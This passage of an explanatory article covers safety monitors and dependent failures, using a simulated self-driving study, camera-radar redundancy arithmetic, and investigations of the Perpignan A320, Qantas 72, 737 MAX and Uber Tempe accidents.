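Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* describes a less formal method that engineers also use. They choose cautious failure rates for both channels, multiply them, and hope that the caution makes up for any dependence between the channels. If two channels each fail 1 time in 1,000 but fail together 1 time in 10,000, the engineers would have to assume that each fails 1 time in 100. They can't know whether their assumed rates are cautious enough unless they already know something about the dependence.

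### Training can make an unchanged monitor less useful

A monitor's miss rate can rise even if the monitor itself doesn't change. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a town and saved five versions of it during training. Their monitor tracked objects ahead using lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and braked when an object came too close for the car's speed.

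The researchers ran each version of the network through 2,400 trips without the monitor. They then repeated the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The miss rate below is the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor's miss rate | Crashes per km with the monitor |
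|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 24% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 43% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 25% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 40% | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the fifth version of the network crashed 42 percent less often than the second without the monitor, but slightly more often with it. Over 100 kilometers, the second version would have crashed 50 times on its own, and the monitor would have prevented 38 of those crashes. The fifth would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor would have prevented about 17. Training eliminated 21 crashes, but the number that the monitor could not prevent stayed at about 12. With twice as many vehicles on the road and the monitor running, the fifth version was 18 percent more likely than the second to crash per kilometer.

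An engineer who assumed that the miss rate measured with the second version still held for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometer for the fifth version across the study's four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174.

The monitor still helped every version, and with it the fifth version crashed less often than the first. The experiment also used an immature car that crashed every few kilometers, and the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. It still rules out the assumption that a safer network always makes a safer car. They conclude that developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

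### Separate camera and radar channels

Some developers of automated cars argue that they can multiply the failure rates of two channels if one detects obstacles with cameras and the other with radar. If each channel misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, the pair would miss only 1 in 100 million. This would also require much less testing, because each channel would have to detect about 30,000 obstacles without a miss, compared with 300 million for a direct test of the pair.

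The different sensors are an advantage. Darkness can blind a camera without affecting a radar, and a metal bridge may cause radar errors without affecting a camera. If such cases are typical, the covariance between the sensors' errors is low and the pair is much safer than either channel alone.

However, even a rare condition that is hard for both can invalidate the multiplication. Suppose very heavy rain accompanies 1 obstacle in 1,000, and each channel overlooks 5 percent of obstacles in such rain. This accounts for 1 miss in 20,000 obstacles, so each channel can still meet its target of 1 in 10,000. But even if the two channels' errors in the rain are unrelated, both overlook an obstacle with probability

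0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000025,

or 1 in 400,000. That is 250 times as often as the developers claim.

The two channels may also share a map, a power supply or the program that combines their results. Both teams may have worked from the same incomplete list of obstacles. If assessors applied Littlewood and Rushby's value of 1 in 100,000 for common faults, they would reject a claim of 1 in 100 million no matter how good the sensors were. If either channel can brake the car on its own, the car will brake for false alarms from either one.

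The simulated car is also evidence against the claim. Its monitor used a different sensor from the driving network and had no learned components, yet its miss rate in normal traffic rose from 24 to 43 percent during training. If its misses had been unrelated to the network's failures, that rate should have stayed roughly constant. The result shows that separate sensors do not guarantee independence, although one simulation cannot show how strongly a real camera and radar depend on each other.

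Developers could measure the dependence by collecting obstacles that the camera channel missed and counting how many the radar channel also missed. To show that the radar misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these, they would need 30,000 camera misses. At one camera miss per 10,000 obstacles, that would take 300 million obstacles, as many as they would need to test the pair directly.

A weaker claim takes much less driving to support. A camera that misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles will miss about 300 in 3 million. If the radar detects all 300, its miss rate on such obstacles is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, which supports a claim that the pair misses no more than 1 obstacle in a million. Developers can reduce the driving further by simulating the conditions in which the camera fails, if the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

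## Accidents in which the monitor was not independent

Developers would need data on hundreds of millions of obstacles to measure how often a car's camera and radar fail together. Accident investigators instead start from a single joint failure and work out what the system and its monitor had in common. They did this for two Airbus flights in 2008, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian.

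### XL Airways Germany 888T: two wrong sensors outvoted the third

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people aboard. XL Airways Germany was about to return the airplane to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its protection against stalling. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, becomes too large. The A320's computers monitor this angle with three sensors and, if it gets too large, add thrust and limit how far the pilot can raise the nose.

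*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two employees of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes how the sensors failed. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the airplane without covering the sensors, and water got inside. The water froze during the cruise and jammed two of the three sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report says they stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal angles for cruising flight.

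The computers compared the three sensors on the assumption that a faulty one would disagree with two healthy ones. In this accident, two faulty sensors gave similar values and the healthy one differed. If the true angle rose to 15 degrees, the three values would be 3.7, 4.2 and 15, and both the majority and the middle value would be wrong. The protection could not trigger, and the pilots' displays also showed the wrong speeds for when it should have triggered.

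The crew began the check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such checks required at least 10,000 feet and a plan for stopping the check if the protection failed. The captain let the airplane slow and pulled his control stick all the way back, expecting the computers to intervene. At 99 knots, the third sensor set off a separate stall warning, and he added thrust and pushed the nose down. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, fully toward nose-up. The computers then switched to a more basic mode without automatic trim, and the captain did not trim by hand. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the airspeed fell to 40 knots, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

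The check was a proof test of a safety monitor, and such a test has to be safe even if the monitor fails. David and Sartorius write that the crew was demonstrating the protection rather than checking it.

The BEA made four recommendations on check flights, the qualification of equipment, changes of control mode and recovery from an approaching stall. Two years after the accident, EASA published safety information on check flights. According to a US Department of Transportation summary, a later American rule required A320-family airplanes to have flight-control computers that better detect blocked sensors, even when several are blocked at once.

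In November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same angle during the climb, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. This time the protection triggered when there was no danger. The angle at which it triggers gets smaller as the airplane approaches the speed of sound, and near the top of the climb that angle fell 0.3 degrees below the frozen values. The computers pushed the nose down, and the airplane lost 4,000 feet before the pilots could level off. During the descent, a computer rejected the data from the third sensor, the only correct one, because it differed from the other two.

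The same kind of fault caused a miss at low speed and a false alarm at high speed. The Lufthansa crew recovered normal control with help from technicians on the ground, who looked at the sensor values and suggested switching off one of the units that process them. A month later, EASA made a similar step an emergency procedure, and afterwards it ordered the replacement of sensors on the A320 family. More sensors of the same kind might not have solved the problem. EASA (2012) reported that all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 had jammed during a climb, possibly because of plates attached to them.

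### Qantas 72: false data passed the filter

Seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The drop injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause in its report *In-flight upset* (2011).

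The A330 has similar stall protection, and on this flight it raised a false alarm. One of three units that process air data began sending brief false values, or spikes, which it labeled as valid. Some spikes gave an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true value was about 2 degrees.

A filter in the flight-control computers was supposed to stop such values. For most measurements, it used the middle one of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot push beyond the two correct ones. But sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the airplane flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. To reduce that risk, Airbus used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and added two safeguards:

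- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computer kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a sensor differed too much for more than one second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

These safeguards had a gap where the 1.2 seconds ended.

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Response of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Jumps to 50.6° | Keeps using the last good value, 2.3° |
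| Less than 1 second | Returns to normal | Does not reject the unit, because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, again 50.6° | Accepts the new average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26°, without checking it |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | Still 50.6° | Commands the nose down |

The filter would have blocked the second spike if it had come half a second after the first and ended before the 1.2 seconds were up. It blocked nearly all the spikes on this flight, but the one that was present when the 1.2 seconds ended made the computers move the elevators by 10 degrees, and the captain's control stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

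The airplane had three primary flight-control computers, each with a command channel and a monitoring channel. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. The monitoring channel could detect a broken processor or a programming mistake in the command channel, but not an error in the specification, because both channels made the same calculation.

The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the first computer eventually detected a mismatch, but the elevators had already moved. That computer handed over control, but the others used the same filter and received the same data. Less than three minutes later, one of them commanded a second, smaller drop. The redundancy still helped somewhat, because the accumulated faults switched the system to a mode without the main stall protection, which reduced the second drop.

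Airbus had redesigned the filter to correct a problem in flight tests before the aircraft was certified, and the new version introduced the gap. The safety analysis considered the possibility that false angle-of-attack data might push the nose down, but not this sequence of spikes. Engineers tested the situation that had led to the redesign. The ATSB thinks the engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically examining how the filter moved from one mode to another.

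Airbus gave crews a procedure for handling the fault and then redesigned the filter. The maker of the air data units agreed to improve their self-test.

The ATSB considered the risk acceptable under the certification guidance, which allowed a hazardous failure up to once in 10 million flight hours, because this was the only known case in 28 million. But with one event in 28 million hours, the true rate could be as high as one in about 6 million at 95 percent confidence, which would exceed the limit.

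Airbus had also considered that two of the A330's sensors might be wrong by the same amount, in which case the filter would reject the correct one. It classed a simultaneous failure of two units as extremely improbable. That estimate was for a different aircraft type from the one that crashed at Perpignan, but the crash shows how a single careless rinse can make such an estimate wrong.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an overloaded crew

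On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading.

Boeing added MCAS to make the airplane handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it moved the horizontal stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On the Lion Air airplane, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian airplane, the sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the other sensor showed about 15.

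An alert should have warned the pilots when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, and in both crashes the difference was well over that limit. Boeing had intended the alert for every airplane, but a software error made it work only on those with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 80 percent of the fleet, including both airplanes that crashed, lacked that display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

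The alert might not have prevented either crash, since it did not switch off MCAS. That was up to the pilots, who were in effect the safety monitor for MCAS. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that they would recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer within seconds and counter it, so it classed the failure in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply to major failures, so the design could rely on one sensor.

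But the sensor also fed the stall warning and corrections to the airspeed and altitude displays. When it failed, the captain's control column shook continuously and the two pilots' instruments disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabilizer movement in a simulator without these other warnings. In terms of the formula for dependent failures, Boeing had estimated the pilots' miss rate under easier conditions than they would face.

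Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. To let it fly again in the United States, the FAA required several changes in November 2020:

- The flight-control computers compare both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- Pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column.
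- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every airplane.

Pilots also had to train for these failures in a simulator. With only two sensors to compare, the fallback is to switch MCAS off, as in a fail-passive landing system. The comparison would not detect two sensors that froze at the same angle, as two did on the XL Airways flight. The limits on what MCAS can do therefore also matter, because they still apply if the comparison fails.

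### Uber in Tempe: the second braking system was off

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and it carried one safety driver. The NTSB found that Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

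The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, because false alarms had made test cars brake hard for no reason. The driver was supposed to act during that second, but the software gave her no warning until the second had passed.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which used a separate radar. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the radars could interfere with each other and the two systems could give the brakes conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo is not a neutral judge of its own system, but the simulations suggest that the disabled monitor could have saved her life.

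The only remaining monitor was the driver, who was looking down toward a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. Tempe police calculated from video inside the car that she had looked down for nearly 7 of the 22 minutes the car was moving, or 31 percent of the time. If dangers arose at random moments, she would have been looking away for almost a third of them.

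An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The car was traveling at 43 miles per hour and was about 108 meters away when the software first detected the pedestrian. With half a second to react and hard braking of 8 meters per second squared, it needed 33 meters to stop. The remaining 75 meters left room for the driver to see her much later than the sensors did.

Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The car did not warn drivers who looked away, a warning that UN rules now require in hands-free cars. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention live, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

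### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

The driver in Tempe shared no sensors or software with the car. Her attention could still depend on the car's performance, because people tend to stop watching a system closely when it almost never fails.

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk point out that the supervisor's miss rate depends on how often the system fails, so improving the system can make supervision harder. They argue that a company should show that its drivers are alert and can handle a failure in time, and that the system's failures are of a kind and frequency that people can supervise.

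Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1 percent of them, so one error goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. The developers then reduce the software's error rate tenfold. The driver, who now sees an error only every 10,000 miles, misses 20 percent of them. One error now goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. The improvement makes the car safer only if the driver's miss rate grows less than tenfold.

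Experiments confirm that people miss more when they watch for a long time or when what they are looking for is rare.

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth (1948) | Spot occasional double jumps of a clock hand for two hours | Missed 16% in the first half hour and 26% in the second |
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) | Notice failures of an automated monitor while doing other tasks | Missed 67% when its reliability was constant and 18% when it varied |
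| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) | Find tools in images like those from baggage scanners | Missed 7% when half the images had one and 30% when 1% did |
| Victor and colleagues (2018) | Supervise a car on a test track that fails to avoid an obstacle after 30 minutes | 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, hit it |

The baggage experiment comes closest to the effect that Koopman and Osyk describe, but it also shows that a higher miss rate does not necessarily mean more danger. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They therefore overlooked a tool in 3.5 percent of all images in the first case and 0.3 percent in the second. Fewer tools got through because tools became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold. If safety drivers behaved the same way, better software would still make test cars safer.

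Whether they do is uncertain, because the volunteers searched for tools only briefly and knew that some would appear, whereas a safety driver may go for weeks without seeing a dangerous error. The test-track result is worrying for a different reason. The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it, and a camera that tracks a driver's eyes would not have detected that expectation.

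A company could measure the effect in its own cars by staging harmless errors, such as a slight drift toward the edge of the lane, and recording how often drivers respond in time. It would have to repeat the test as the software improved, and stage the errors rarely enough that they did not keep the drivers alert.

### What accident investigations can and can't show

In each of these accidents, correct information was available on board. The A320 had one working angle-of-attack sensor and the A330 had three, with two units still processing the data correctly. Each 737 MAX had a second sensor, and the Volvo had its own radar. The designers or operators had either combined the correct information with wrong data in a way that let the wrong data override it, or had not connected it to anything that could intervene. Knight Capital similarly had not connected a position limit to the system that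 sent its orders. Making better use of the existing sensors would have helped more than adding another.

Engineers also had not accounted for most of the shared causes. A rinse jammed two sensors at once, a redesign put the same gap in every computer, and a failed sensor distracted the pilots who were supposed to deal with its effects. A calculation based on the failure rates of individual parts would have included none of these.

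Accidents are a poor guide to how often a system failure also disables the monitor, because investigators seldom study failures that the monitor handled. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 system failures in a year. Its monitors handle 990 of them, the other ten end in accidents, and investigators find a shared cause in nine. The share of all system failures that also disable the monitor could be less than 1 percent, even though the share among accidents is 90 percent. Investigators would have to examine the 990 harmless failures to find the true share.

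Even when investigators look for harmless cases, they may find only a few. The ATSB knew of three flights on which an air data unit had produced the same kind of spikes, and the aircraft suddenly dived on only one of them. The best estimate is that such a fault gets past the filter one time in three, but the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 91 percent.

Recoveries can also reveal a dangerous fault before it kills anyone. The Lion Air airplane had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, the evening before the crash. That crew switched off the electric stabilizer trim, which stopped MCAS, and landed safely. Their written report did not mention switching off the trim or the shaking of the control column, and mechanics released the airplane for its final flight the next morning.
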